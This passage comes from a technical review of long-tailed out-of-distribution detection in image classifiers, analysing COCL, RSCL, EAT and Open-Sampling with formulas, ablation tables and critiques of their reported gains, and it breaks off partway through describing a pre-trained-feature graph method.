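$$\frac{P(y=k+1\mid x)}{1-P(y=k+1\mid x)} = \frac{1}{n_{k+1}^{\tau}}\cdot\frac{e^{f_{k+1}(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{f_j(x)}/n_j^{\tau}},$$

so a different $n_{k+1}$ would multiply every image's odds by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking. The choice would matter to someone who used a fixed threshold, such as rejecting every input with an outlier probability above 50%. The improvement in detection comes from the other part of the formula, which gives evidence for a truck 100 times the weight of evidence for an airplane.

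### What each part of COCL contributes

| Parts of COCL | CIFAR10-LT: AUROC | Accuracy | CIFAR100-LT: AUROC | Accuracy | ImageNet-LT: AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class only | 89.91 | 74.48 | 73.56 | 41.54 | 68.67 | 44.77 |
| + tail prototypes | 91.23 | 74.58 | 75.14 | 41.93 | 70.08 | 44.59 |
| + head margin loss | 91.08 | 74.61 | 74.70 | 42.42 | 69.64 | 45.00 |
| + both training losses | 91.74 | 75.20 | 76.09 | 42.46 | 70.78 | 45.24 |
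| + calibration only | 92.06 | 79.40 | 75.51 | 45.62 | 70.37 | 50.16 |
| All three | 93.28 | 81.56 | 78.25 | 46.41 | 71.85 | 51.11 |

Calibration alone gives nearly two thirds of the AUROC gain on CIFAR10-LT, without changing the training. On the other two datasets, the two training losses together contribute more than calibration. On CIFAR100-LT, using all three adds 4.69 points, slightly more than the gain from the two losses plus the gain from calibration alone.

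Calibration accounts for most of the accuracy gain, especially for rare classes. It raises tail accuracy from 56.52% to 76.57% on CIFAR10-LT, from 12.06% to 28.44% on CIFAR100-LT and from 8.02% to 26.03% on ImageNet-LT. The two training losses raise it by less than two points on each dataset. They make tail images easier to tell from outliers, but the network still tends to give a head-class label to the tail images it accepts.

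On CIFAR10-LT, the full COCL method raises the AUROC for tail images against OOD images from 84.84% with the plain outlier class to 91.91%. For head images, the AUROC rises only from 95.79% to 96.34%. COCL also helps less when the classes are less imbalanced. Its AUROC gain over the plain outlier class on CIFAR10-LT is 3.37 points at an imbalance ratio of 100, 1.41 at 50 and 0.51 at 10.

COCL depends heavily on auxiliary outliers, at least on CIFAR10-LT. When Peng and colleagues trained it without them, the AUROC of its energy score fell from 89.75% to 76.38%, well below the 85.06% of a plain classifier with logit adjustment. With outliers, COCL beat the plain classifier on CIFAR10-LT but only matched it on CIFAR100-LT (73.46% against 73.44%). These scores leave out the outlier logit, so they measure how COCL's training affects the known classes rather than how well its full detector works.

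### A temperature for each class

COCL's tail loss uses the same temperature for every class. Feng and colleagues argue that this is poorly suited to long-tailed data in a paper posted in September 2025 and later published in the Findings of CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. They call the combination of a tail loss and a head loss "separate class learning", and their own version Refined Separate Class Learning (RSCL).

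A fixed temperature applies the same pull and push to classes with 5,000 images and classes with 50. To show that this matters, Feng and colleagues report that the detection performance of PASCL, COCL and TSCL (an earlier method from the same group) on CIFAR100-LT changes with the temperature. This is a reason to tune the temperature, but it doesn't establish that each class needs its own. When Miao and colleagues tested COCL on CIFAR10-LT, temperatures from 0.02 to 0.2 gave AUROCs between 92.22% and 93.28%, which they describe as stable. Accuracy varied more, from 77.87% to 81.56%.

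RSCL sets the temperature of class $c$ in epoch $e$ of $E$ to

$$\hat\tau_c = \tau\Big[1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{e}{E}}\,\sqrt{\hat n_c}\,\Big], \qquad \hat n_c = \frac{N_c}{\sqrt{\sum_i N_i^2}},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training images in the class and $\tau = 0.1$. On CIFAR10-LT, $\hat n_c$ is 0.80 for airplane, 0.10 for deer and 0.008 for truck, so the temperatures over 200 epochs are:

| Class | Start | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
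|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Deer | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| Truck | 0.100 | 0.094 | 0.091 |

The differences are smaller when there are more classes, because each $\hat n_c$ is smaller. On CIFAR100-LT, the largest class ends at 0.045.

The head loss uses each outlier $o$ as an anchor and pulls it towards a prototype $w$ of the outlier class, which comes from that class's weights in the last layer:

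$$L_{head}(o) = -\log\frac{e^{z(o)^\top w/\tau}}{e^{z(o)^\top w/\tau} + \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{head}} e^{z(o)^\top z(h)/\hat\tau_{c(h)}}}.$$

The temperature changes only for the head images. Suppose an outlier has a similarity of 0.9 to the prototype, which gives an exponent of 9. At the start of training, an airplane image needs a similarity of 0.9 to the outlier to count as much as the prototype. By the end, 0.095 is enough, so training pushes outliers away from airplanes they resemble only slightly.

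The tail loss is a supervised contrastive loss with tail images and tail prototypes as anchors. Comparisons within the tail use $\hat\tau_c$, and comparisons with outliers keep $\tau$:

$$L_{tail}(x) = -\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p\in P(x)}\log\frac{e^{z(x)^\top z(p)/\hat\tau_{c(x)}}}{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{tail}} e^{z(x)^\top z(a)/\hat\tau_{c(x)}} + \sum_{o} e^{z(x)^\top z(o)/\tau}}.$$

Lowering the temperature can weaken the pull within a tail class, although Feng and colleagues say it strengthens that pull and so makes tail images easier to tell from outliers. Suppose a deer has a similarity of 0.6 to another deer and 0.5 to an outlier, and ignore all other images. With both temperatures at 0.1, the outlier contributes 27% of the sum in the denominator. With the final deer temperature of 0.068, it contributes only 2%. The loss is then close to zero, and the pull towards the other deer is about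 nine times weaker. The class-wise temperature probably has a stronger effect in the head loss.

Replacing the square root with a linear rule, $\tau[1 - \frac{e}{E}\hat n_c]$, lowered AUROC on CIFAR10-LT from 93.46% to 92.15% and accuracy from 79.14% to 76.77%. Feng and colleagues explain that a linear rule could scale the temperature too aggressively for tail classes. But $\hat n_c$ is below 1, so its square root is larger than $\hat n_c$, and the square-root rule lowers the temperature of every class further. For example, the temperature for the deer class ends at 0.068 with the square root and 0.090 with the linear rule. The square root's gain might therefore come from lower temperatures overall. Testing a lower fixed temperature for all classes would distinguish between the two explanations.

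### Sorting outliers by the classes they resemble

RSCL also changes which outliers the network trains on. For each batch of $B$ ID images, it draws $3B$ candidates from the auxiliary outliers and gives each one a score, the total softmax probability of the tail classes:

$$S(o) = 1 - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{head}} \frac{e^{f_i(o)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{f_j(o)}}.$$

The highest-scoring third of the candidates are "tail-class-like", the middle third are "neutral", and the lowest-scoring third are "head-class-like". For the first three quarters of training, each batch contains equal numbers from the three groups. In the last quarter, each batch contains only neutral outliers, which Feng and colleagues consider more ambiguous and harder to detect.

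The printed formula has a logarithm before the fraction, which contradicts the description in the text and would sort outliers wrongly. RSCL counts four head classes on CIFAR10-LT. With the logarithm, an outlier with head probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005 scores 15.5, while one with a probability of 0.1 for every class scores 10.2. The first outlier would count as more tail-like, although the network is almost certain it is an airplane. Without the logarithm, the scores are 0.005 and 0.6.

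For the first 150 of 200 epochs, RSCL's mining takes equal numbers of outliers from the three thirds of a random sample. This gives every candidate the same one-in-three chance of selection as random sampling would, and only makes the mix more even from batch to batch. RSCL therefore trains on roughly the same outliers as other methods during these epochs, and most of the benefit presumably comes from the last 50.

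"Neutral" is also relative. If the network assigns most outliers to head classes, the middle third will resemble head classes too. The score doesn't include the outlier logit, so an outlier that the network already rejects with certainty can still be selected. NTOM instead sorts outliers by the probability the network gives the outlier class. For balanced CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues drew 400,000 candidates per epoch, skipped the 50,000 with the lowest probabilities and trained on the next 100,000.

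### What the refinements add

Feng and colleagues ran their ablation on CIFAR100-LT. FPR95 is now the share of ID images wrongly rejected.

| Training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class only | 73.93 | 64.90 | 39.94 |
| + tail and head losses, fixed temperature | 74.15 | 65.81 | 40.11 |
| + outlier mining | 75.29 | 63.33 | 41.70 |
| + class-wise temperature, no mining | 75.23 | 64.88 | 42.05 |
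| RSCL (both refinements) | 76.11 | 62.86 | 42.81 |
| RSCL without the head loss | 74.87 | 63.63 | 40.25 |
| RSCL without the tail loss | 75.06 | 64.57 | 43.02 |

The two losses have almost no effect without the refinements. Each refinement adds about 1.1 points of AUROC, and together they add 1.96, compared with a standard deviation of 0.34 over six runs of the full method. Mining accounts for most of the improvement in FPR95. Removing the tail loss worsens detection but slightly raises accuracy, so the tail loss doesn't seem to help the network classify images.

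For the comparison with COCL, Feng and colleagues removed COCL's calibration because RSCL has nothing similar. This table adds the original COCL results:

| Method | CIFAR10-LT: AUROC | Accuracy | CIFAR100-LT: AUROC | Accuracy | ImageNet-LT: AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 89.91 | 75.30 | 72.51 | 41.54 | 75.61 | 39.89 |
| COCL without calibration, re-run | 91.66 | 74.87 | 74.68 | 41.80 | 72.10 | 42.71 |
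| TSCL | 92.06 | 76.10 | 74.08 | 40.11 | 75.04 | 43.89 |
| RSCL | 93.46 | 79.14 | 76.11 | 42.81 | 78.90 | 46.19 |
| COCL with calibration, original | 93.28 | 81.56 | 78.25 | 46.41 | 71.85 | 51.11 |

On CIFAR10-LT, the re-run closely matches COCL's own ablation, where the version without calibration had an AUROC of 91.74% and an accuracy of 75.20%. RSCL beats that version on every dataset, most clearly on ImageNet-LT. On that dataset, even DAC, which lacks COCL's extra losses, detects better than COCL, so those losses may not work as well with 1,000 classes.

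The original COCL beats RSCL by 2.14 points of AUROC on CIFAR100-LT and has higher accuracy on all three datasets, although Feng and colleagues state that RSCL is better at detection. RSCL could use the same calibration without retraining, since it has an outlier logit and the class counts. Its accuracy on the smaller half of the CIFAR100-LT classes is only 22.86%, which suggests that the calibration could help.

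RSCL's advantage over the re-run COCL shrinks as the classes become more equal in size. On CIFAR100-LT, it is 1.43 points of AUROC at an imbalance ratio of 100, 0.43 at 50 and 0.19 at 20. Neither refinement greatly improves detection of unknown images that closely resemble the known ones. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set for CIFAR100-LT, RSCL reaches an AUROC of 63.14%, compared with 62.07% for OE.

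## Several abstention classes and synthetic tail images

COCL and RSCL train the model to put every outlier in a single class. EAT, which Wei and colleagues posted in December 2023, spreads the outliers over several abstention classes. It also pastes tail images onto new backgrounds, averages three classifier heads and fine-tunes them with logit adjustment.

### Labels the model chooses for itself

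The network has $k$ outputs for the known classes and $r$ more for outliers, with $r = 3$ on CIFAR10-LT and $r = 30$ on CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT. The outliers come without labels, so the network supplies them. At each training step, every outlier gets a "virtual label", the abstention class that currently has the highest logit:

$$L_{out} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{out}}\big[-\log p_{\tilde y}(x)\big], \qquad \tilde y = \arg\max_{c \in \{k+1,\dots,k+r\}} f_c(x).$$

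The total loss is the usual classification loss plus 0.05 times this term. The individual abstention classes do not represent anything specific, so the OOD score is the sum of their $r$ probabilities.

The following example traces one outlier, a street sign, through two training steps. The network has two known classes and three abstention classes (A1 to A3). The logits are invented, and for simplicity each step changes them directly, with a step size of 1, whereas real training changes the weights.

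| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane logit | 2.00 | 1.46 | 1.15 |
| Truck logit | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| A1 logit | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| A2 logit | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.36 |
| A3 logit | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Probability of A2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| OOD score | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

At the start, the network classifies the sign as an airplane, but the virtual label can only be an abstention class, and A2 has the highest probability of those. The first step raises the A2 logit by $1 - 0.20 = 0.80$ and lowers every other logit by its own probability. A2 is still the most probable abstention class at the second step, so the sign keeps its label. In real training, updates on many other images change the weights before the same outlier appears again, so its label can change.

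Both steps also lower A1 and A3, although their probabilities count towards the OOD score. An outlier with a probability of 0.33 for each abstention class would have an almost perfect score of 0.99 but still have a loss of 1.11. Training on the summed probability, with $-\log \sum_{j} p_j$ over the abstention classes, would match the score and need no virtual labels. The paper's ablation doesn't include this version.

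Virtual labels come from SOFL, the method in *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020). Unlike EAT, SOFL gives the outlier a random abstention class when a known class has the highest logit overall, as airplane does at the start of the example. SOFL also trains on ID images alone first and adds the outliers later, while EAT uses both from the beginning.

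### One class or several

Wei and colleagues argue that a single abstention class is a poor fit for outliers as varied as street signs and plates of food. With several, similar outliers can move closer together, which should separate them more clearly from the known classes.

A linear last layer with one abstention class can't separate a known class from outliers on both sides of it. Suppose the layer receives a single feature $h$, with outliers at $h = -1$ and $h = 1$ and a known class at $h = 0$. The abstention logit minus the known logit is a linear function of $h$, so its value at 0 is the average of its values at −1 and 1. If the abstention class has the higher logit at both ends, it also has the higher logit in the middle. Two abstention classes with logits $4h - 2$ and $-4h - 2$, against a known logit of 0, give an OOD score of 0.88 at both ends and 0.21 in the middle.

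A deep network can get around this, because its earlier layers can move all the outliers to one side before they reach the last layer. How much several classes help therefore has to be measured, and the evidence suggests a small effect. Mohseni and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 abstention classes on balanced CIFAR-10, and the AUROCs had a standard deviation of only 0.31 points. On CIFAR-100, with 1 to 100 classes, the standard deviation was 5.40 points, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the effect as mild. Wei and colleagues found that the number of classes made little difference to EAT on CIFAR10-LT over the range they tried.

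*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* re-runs both DAC, which adds one extra class, and SOFL, which adds several. SOFL's AUROC is higher by 0.69 points on CIFAR10-LT, 0.46 on CIFAR100-LT and 0.57 on ImageNet-LT, but its accuracy is lower on all three. On the CIFAR sets, the AUROC gains are about the size of the spread between runs. The two methods also have different training schedules, so the gains may not come from the number of extra classes.

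### Could every outlier end up in the same class?

EAT's loss does not prevent this. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) point out in *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* that a network that assigns all its own labels can minimise its loss by giving every image the same label.

Training can also drift in that direction. The features entering a ResNet's last layer are averages of non-negative numbers, so a step that raises A2 for one outlier tends to raise it for others too. Suppose a plate of food has logits of 1.0 for A1 and 0.9 for A2, and the street sign's first step affects the plate half as strongly as the sign. The plate's logits become 0.94 and 1.30, and its label switches to A2. The random starting weights work against this drift because they make some outliers score higher on A1 and others on A2, and a batch that contains both kinds can strengthen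 both labels.

Collapse would do less damage in EAT than in the setting of Asano and colleagues, where the network has no true labels. EAT's known images keep their labels, so the features would still have to separate airplanes from trucks. If every outlier ended up in A2, EAT would have one ordinary outlier class and some unused outputs. Its low sensitivity to the number of abstention classes is consistent with this, but also with several classes being in use and adding little. Counting the outliers in each abstention class would distinguish the two cases, but Wei and colleagues don't report those counts.

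To prevent collapse, Asano and colleagues require the labels to divide the data into groups of equal size. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (2022), the most widely used constraint maximises the entropy of the group sizes, which for three groups is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ if they are equal and 0 if all the data falls into one. The survey warns that such constraints suit balanced data, and there is no reason to expect 300,000 assorted photographs to form three equal groups. SOFL's random labels are a weaker safeguard. They give every abstention class some outliers early on, but an outlier no longer gets a random label once its top prediction is an abstention class.

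### What the gradient-noise proposition proves

Wei and colleagues support virtual labels with a proposition about gradients. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, it gives the amount that an outlier $x$ adds to the gradient of the classification loss, leaving out the loss weight:

$$\text{EAT:}\quad -\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_{\tilde y}(x)}{p_{\tilde y}(x)}, \qquad\qquad \text{OE:}\quad -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_j(x)}{p_j(x)} .$$

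The proof derives these two formulas by applying the chain rule to $-\log p_{\tilde y}$ and to the OE loss. It does not show which gradient leads to a better detector.

Wei and colleagues build on this by calling both terms noise. They say that EAT's noise helps training escape local minima because it changes direction with the virtual label, while OE's noise is constant. But OE's term also varies with the outliers in the batch and the current weights, and only the set of classes it averages over is fixed.

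The idea of escaping local minima comes from *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021), by a different group, Wei, Tao and colleagues. They gave every outlier a new random label from the known classes in each epoch. The resulting gradient equals OE's on average, with random fluctuations around it. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, their plots showed a flat minimum with random labels and a sharp one with OE.

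The image and the current weights determine EAT's virtual label, so it isn't random. Training on that label makes the same choice more likely next time, as with the street sign. The evidence for random labels therefore doesn't apply to EAT, and the EAT paper doesn't measure how flat its minima are.

Wei and colleagues also say that virtual labels make the network less likely to assign outliers to known classes. This follows from the loss, because the known classes share only the probability not assigned to the virtual label. The same is true with a single outlier class.

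### Pasted images, three heads and fine-tuning

EAT uses CutMix to create extra tail images:

$$x' = M \odot x_{back} + (1 - M)\odot x_{tail}.$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the background stays and 0 where the tail image goes. The background is a head-class image or an outlier, and the composite keeps the tail label. For example, a 20 × 20 patch from a truck image covers 39% of a 32 × 32 street-sign image, and the composite is labeled as a truck. Some patches will show only sky, so the composites get a weight of 0.05 in the loss.

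The same street sign can now appear alone, labeled as an outlier, or behind a truck, labeled as a truck. The network has to use the object rather than the background to tell these images apart. Pasting changes only the background, though, and adds no new trucks. CMO had already pasted rare-class images onto other training images. EAT differs by using outliers as backgrounds, but its ablation doesn't compare them with head-class backgrounds.

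The three heads share one feature extractor. Each has its own random starting weights and chooses its own virtual labels, so the sign may belong to A2 in one head and A1 in another. The OOD score averages the three sums:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\;\sum_{j=k+1}^{k+r} p^{(i)}_j(x).$$

Finally, EAT fine-tunes on ID images with the logit-adjusted loss, for ten epochs on the CIFAR sets and one on ImageNet-LT. According to the paper's settings, this step also updates the batch normalisation layers, but the appendix mentions only the final layer. EAT evidently uses the fine-tuned network for both classification and detection, since fine-tuning changes its detection results, whereas PASCL keeps its original layers for detection.

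### What the ablation measures

Wei and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested with SVHN as the OOD data. FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected. The last row gives their results for plain OE.

| Version | CIFAR10-LT: AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy | CIFAR100-LT: AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EAT | 97.92 | 9.87 | 81.31 | 83.11 | 47.78 | 46.23 |
| No virtual labels | 84.91 | 47.46 | 77.48 | 74.04 | 63.58 | 46.68 |
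| No fine-tuning | 96.10 | 16.87 | 78.49 | 81.77 | 54.53 | 43.34 |
| No pasted images | 96.62 | 14.92 | 79.63 | 79.52 | 55.89 | 43.93 |
| One head | 97.08 | 13.86 | 80.38 | 80.70 | 52.86 | 45.82 |
| Two heads | 97.62 | 11.43 | 80.49 | 82.13 | 50.51 | 46.32 |
| Plain OE | 95.10 | 16.15 | 73.84 | 77.61 | 58.04 | 39.04 |

Removing virtual labels lowers AUROC on CIFAR10-LT by 13 points, by far the largest effect in the ablation. But the remaining method, which still has pasting, three heads and fine-tuning, scores ten points below plain OE. The paper doesn't specify what replaces the virtual labels. If it is OE's uniform target with EAT's weight of 0.05, the outlier term has a tenth of its usual weight in OE. If the outliers serve only as backgrounds, the network never learns to reject them.

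In either case, the 13 points don't measure the advantage of virtual labels over a properly weighted OE loss. The full EAT method gains only 2.82 points over OE on this test. The ablation also has no row with a single outlier class, which would test the central idea directly.

Using one head instead of three lowers AUROC by 0.84 points on CIFAR10-LT and 2.41 on CIFAR100-LT. The full method's standard deviations over six runs are 0.36 and 2.83 points, so only the CIFAR10-LT difference is larger than the standard deviation. Wei and colleagues chose SVHN because most methods' results fluctuate on it, which makes small effects harder to detect.

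### Results and the role of fine-tuning

The published comparison with PASCL uses the mean over the six OOD sets for CIFAR:

| ID dataset | AUROC: PASCL → EAT | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 90.99 → 92.87 | 33.36 → 28.83 | 77.08 → 81.31 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 73.32 → 75.45 | 67.44 → 64.01 | 43.10 → 46.23 |
| ImageNet-LT | 68.00 → 69.84 | 87.53 → 87.63 | 45.49 → 46.79 |

On the CIFAR sets, the gains in all three measures are larger than the spread between runs. On ImageNet-LT, AUROC rises while FPR95 stays the same, because the improvement comes at thresholds that let more OOD images through. At the threshold that catches 80% of OOD images, the detector wrongly rejects 57.81% of ID images, compared with 62.48% for PASCL.

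EAT's accuracy gain on ImageNet-LT comes from the head classes, where it reaches 59.46%, compared with 54.73% for PASCL and 54.29% for OE. On tail classes, EAT reaches 34.12%, above OE's 20.90% but below PASCL's 36.26%.

The gains also depend on the kind of unknown image. With CIFAR100-LT as ID data, AUROC rises by 2.3 to 4.3 points over PASCL on Textures, SVHN, LSUN and Places365, but by only 0.14 points on Tiny ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, AUROC falls from PASCL's 62.33% to 61.62%, below OE's 62.23%. Abstention classes trained on miscellaneous outliers apparently do little to help detect unknown objects that resemble the known ones.

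EAT loses most of its advantage over PASCL when the imbalance is milder. On CIFAR10-LT with a ratio of 50, the two have nearly equal AUROCs (94.06% for EAT and 93.94% for PASCL) and accuracies (85.57% and 85.44%), and EAT's FPR95 is worse (24.03% against 22.80%).

EAT does worse than PASCL on ACC95 on CIFAR100-LT (70.55% against 72.43%), but this is partly because it keeps more of the difficult ID images. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest counting the ID images that a method both keeps and classifies correctly:

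$$N_{correct} = N\,(1 - \text{FPR95})\cdot \text{ACC95}.$$

Of the $N = 10{,}000$ test images, EAT gets 2,540 right by this measure, PASCL 2,358 and OE 2,215.

Much of EAT's lead in detection seems to come from fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues re-ran both methods without it:

| Without fine-tuning | CIFAR10-LT: AUROC | Accuracy | CIFAR100-LT: AUROC | Accuracy | ImageNet-LT: AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
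| PASCL | 90.53 | 75.94 | 73.10 | 39.95 | 68.63 | 45.29 |
| EAT | 90.98 | 78.74 | 72.97 | 42.71 | 69.55 | 43.74 |

EAT is still almost three points more accurate on the CIFAR sets, but the two methods detect out-of-distribution inputs about equally well there. The pattern is the same with larger networks on CIFAR100-LT, where the AUROCs are 73.81% and 73.66% for ResNet-34 and 73.04% and 73.07% for ResNet-50. On ImageNet-LT, both are far behind DAC's 75.61%, so EAT did worse there with 30 abstention classes than DAC did with one.

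Fine-tuning on ID images alone improves detection, possibly because, as with COCL's calibration, higher tail logits leave less of a truck image's probability to the abstention classes.

Later papers that compare their methods with EAT do not always report the same figures for it. He and colleagues report that PATT's AUROC on CIFAR100-LT is 1.84 points higher than EAT's, but PATT's 76.25% is only 0.80 points above the figure in the EAT paper. On CIFAR10-LT, EAT has a higher AUROC than PATT. VMF-GOS, the method with artificial outliers by Peng and colleagues, has a slightly lower AUROC than EAT on CIFAR10-LT but classifies more accurately. When each detector rejects 10% of the ID images, VMF-GOS labels 88.51% of the rest correctly, compared with 84.40% for EAT.

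### Adding EAT to other classifiers

EAT changes the outputs, the training images and the loss, so it can extend other methods for long-tailed classification. On CIFAR100-LT, adding EAT to RIDE raised AUROC by 6 points and AUPR by 7.24, and adding it to GLMC raised AUROC by 8 points and AUPR by 5.13.

Neither combination detects as well as EAT alone (an AUROC of 75.45%), and both are close to plain OE (72.91%). RIDE and GLMC had never trained on outliers, so the gain may come mostly from the outliers rather than from how EAT uses them. Training RIDE and GLMC with plain OE would separate the two effects, but Wei and colleagues didn't report that test. The combinations do classify better than OE, by about 9 and 13 points.

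## The outlier images and pre-trained features the methods depend on

EAT and most of the other detectors use auxiliary outliers to learn what unknown inputs look like, and nearly all of them take these outliers from the same two collections. For CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT, the outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of 32 × 32 pictures gathered from the web. Wang and colleagues name the whole collection as their source. Other papers use 300K Random Images, a sample that Hendrycks and colleagues published with the code for OE.

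For ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Extra, a set of 517,711 outlier images from 500 classes. They chose the classes at random from ImageNet-22k, the full version of ImageNet, after leaving out the 1,000 ID classes. The set has more than four outliers for every training image. Its classes average about 1,000 images each, while the smallest ID class has 5.

The creators of Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 because it contained offensive images and labels. Anyone repeating the CIFAR experiments now has to use an old copy, the 300,000-image sample or a substitute. That choice may affect the results, so researchers should report exactly which file they used.

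Both collections are closely related to the test data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of Tiny Images. ImageNet-Extra and the test set ImageNet-1k-OOD are both random draws from ImageNet-22k, so the training outliers are about as representative of the test unknowns as they could be without sharing their classes. Few real deployments would have such representative outliers. This doesn't make the benchmarks easy, though, because the ID images also come from these sources.

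Liu and colleagues also tested a different kind of OOD image, using Waterbirds as the ID data and similar backgrounds from Places as the OOD data. Waterbirds is an imbalanced set of water birds and land birds in which the background usually indicates the class. PASCL reached an AUROC of 79.00%, and adding ImOOD raised it to 83.27%. Liu and colleagues warn that a detector's learned boundary could fail on OOD inputs unlike the auxiliary outliers, and they suggest adapting the boundary during use.

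### Open-Sampling: random labels for outliers

Outliers can also help with classification. *Open-Sampling* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2022) gives each outlier a random label from the known classes, choosing rare classes more often. The EAT paper, which is by a different group, cites random-label experiments by Wei, Tao and colleagues.

Labelling a street sign "truck" sounds harmful, but a theorem in the paper shows that it needn't be if every label is equally likely. With $N$ training images and $M$ outliers, the combined data have the density

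$$P_{mix}(x,y) = \frac{N\,P(x,y) + M\,P_{out}(x)/k}{N+M}.$$

The outlier term is the same for every class, so adding it doesn't change which class is most probable. Suppose the training data support "truck" over "airplane" for some image by 5 to 3, and outliers add 2 to each of ten classes. Truck still leads, by 7 to 5. If every outlier were labeled "airplane" instead, airplane would gain all 20 and lead by 23 to 5.

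The theorem does not explain why some outlier labels reduce test accuracy. Wei and colleagues also assume that ID and OOD images never overlap, so $P_{out}(x)$ is zero for every ID image, and its most probable class would stay the same whatever labels the outliers had. Yet test accuracy fell when they gave all the outliers the label of one rare class. The harm must come from how a network generalises from one image to similar ones, which the theorem leaves out.

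Assigning new labels in every epoch limits this harm. The street sign may be labeled a truck in one epoch and a ship in the next, so the network can't learn a stable rule that street signs are trucks. Fixed labels worked poorly with a small outlier set, but with a large set they worked almost as well as changing labels.

Equal labels leave the class imbalance in place, so Open-Sampling tilts them towards rare classes. An outlier gets label $j$ with probability

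$$\Gamma_j = \frac{\alpha - \pi_j}{k\alpha - 1},$$

where $\pi_j$ is the class prior, counted on the training data. The constant $\alpha$ must be at least as large as the biggest prior. At that minimum, the largest class gets no outliers, and as $\alpha$ grows the labels approach a uniform distribution. The default is the largest prior plus the smallest. For CIFAR10-LT this gives:

| Class | Share of training images | Share of outlier labels, default $\alpha$ | With $\alpha = 5$ |
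|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 40.3% | 0.1% | 9.4% |
| Automobile | 24.2% | 5.4% | 9.7% |
| Cat | 8.7% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| Truck | 0.4% | 13.1% | 10.2% |

The training loss adds a weighted classification loss on the outliers:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{in}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{out}\big[k\,\Gamma_{\tilde y}\,(-\log p_{\tilde y}(x))\big],$$

where $\tilde y$ is the random label. Averaging over the labels shows how close this is to OE. The expected loss for an outlier is $k\sum_j \Gamma_j^2(-\log p_j)$, which with equal labels is exactly the OE term. With the default labels, the loss is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to $\Gamma_j^2$, or about 15% for truck and almost nothing for airplane. Open-Sampling is therefore, on average, OE with a target that steers outliers away from head classes. The top probability in that target is still low, so MSP can still work as a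 detection score.

With a ResNet-32 and an imbalance ratio of 100, the accuracies were:

| Training | CIFAR10-LT: without → with Open-Sampling | CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.61 → 77.62 | 37.59 → 40.26 |
| LDAM with delayed re-weighting | 78.08 → 79.82 | 42.84 → 44.07 |
| Balanced Softmax | 78.03 → 79.05 | 42.11 → 42.86 |
| Self-supervised pre-training | 74.58 → 79.38 | 43.00 → 43.57 |

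The paper reports the first gain as 8.39%, a relative figure; the absolute gain is 6.01 points. With Balanced Softmax, which already builds the class prior into the loss, the gain is about one point or less. On Places-LT, a long-tailed set of scenes, Open-Sampling had the best overall accuracy of the methods in the table (38.2%, against 37.6% for the next best), but did worse than that method on the rarest classes (26.8% against 28.6%).

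Wei and colleagues also tested detection on CIFAR10-LT, averaging over three kinds of noise and seven image sets:

| Training | AUROC | AUPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP score | 75.20 | 32.71 | 71.83 |
| OE with the class prior as target | 84.15 | 36.86 | 66.74 |
| Open-Sampling, default $\alpha$ | 92.40 | 58.38 | 77.62 |
| Open-Sampling, $\alpha = 5$ | 94.26 | 75.91 | 75.16 |

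The OE baseline is unusual in using the class prior as its target, so training pushes the network towards giving every outlier a 40% probability of being an airplane. This makes outliers look more like known images than the uniform target does, which probably explains much of OE's poor result. The version with $\alpha = 5$, whose labels are almost uniform, has the best AUROC and AUPR but is 2.46 points less accurate than the default. Favouring rare classes seems to improve classification but worsen detection somewhat.

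Open-Sampling has a smaller advantage over OE on the SC-OOD test sets, where OE has its usual uniform target. Liu and colleagues list AUROCs of 91.94% for Open-Sampling and 89.77% for OE on CIFAR10-LT, and 74.37% and 72.91%, respectively, on CIFAR100-LT.

*Open-Sampling* also tested which outliers help classification. Gaussian noise helped less than real photographs, and 50,000 images from CIFAR-100 worked nearly as well as the same number from 300K Random Images. The number of classes among the outliers made almost no difference. The paper describes the effect of sample size as slight, but with only 5,000 outliers accuracy fell to about 73.3%, losing most of the gain over plain cross-entropy. Detection, which these tests did not measure, might depend more on variety, because the outliers then have to represent every kind of unknown input.

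### A graph over pre-trained features

Outlier images help a network learn what to reject, but not what a training class such as "truck" looks like. Udayangani and colleagues use a five-step method that gets this information from a network pre-trained on a larger dataset, then lets the predictions for similar images influence one another.

1. **Pre-trained features.** For the CIFAR experiments, a ResNet18 first learns to classify Downsampled ImageNet, a 32 × 32 version of ImageNet.

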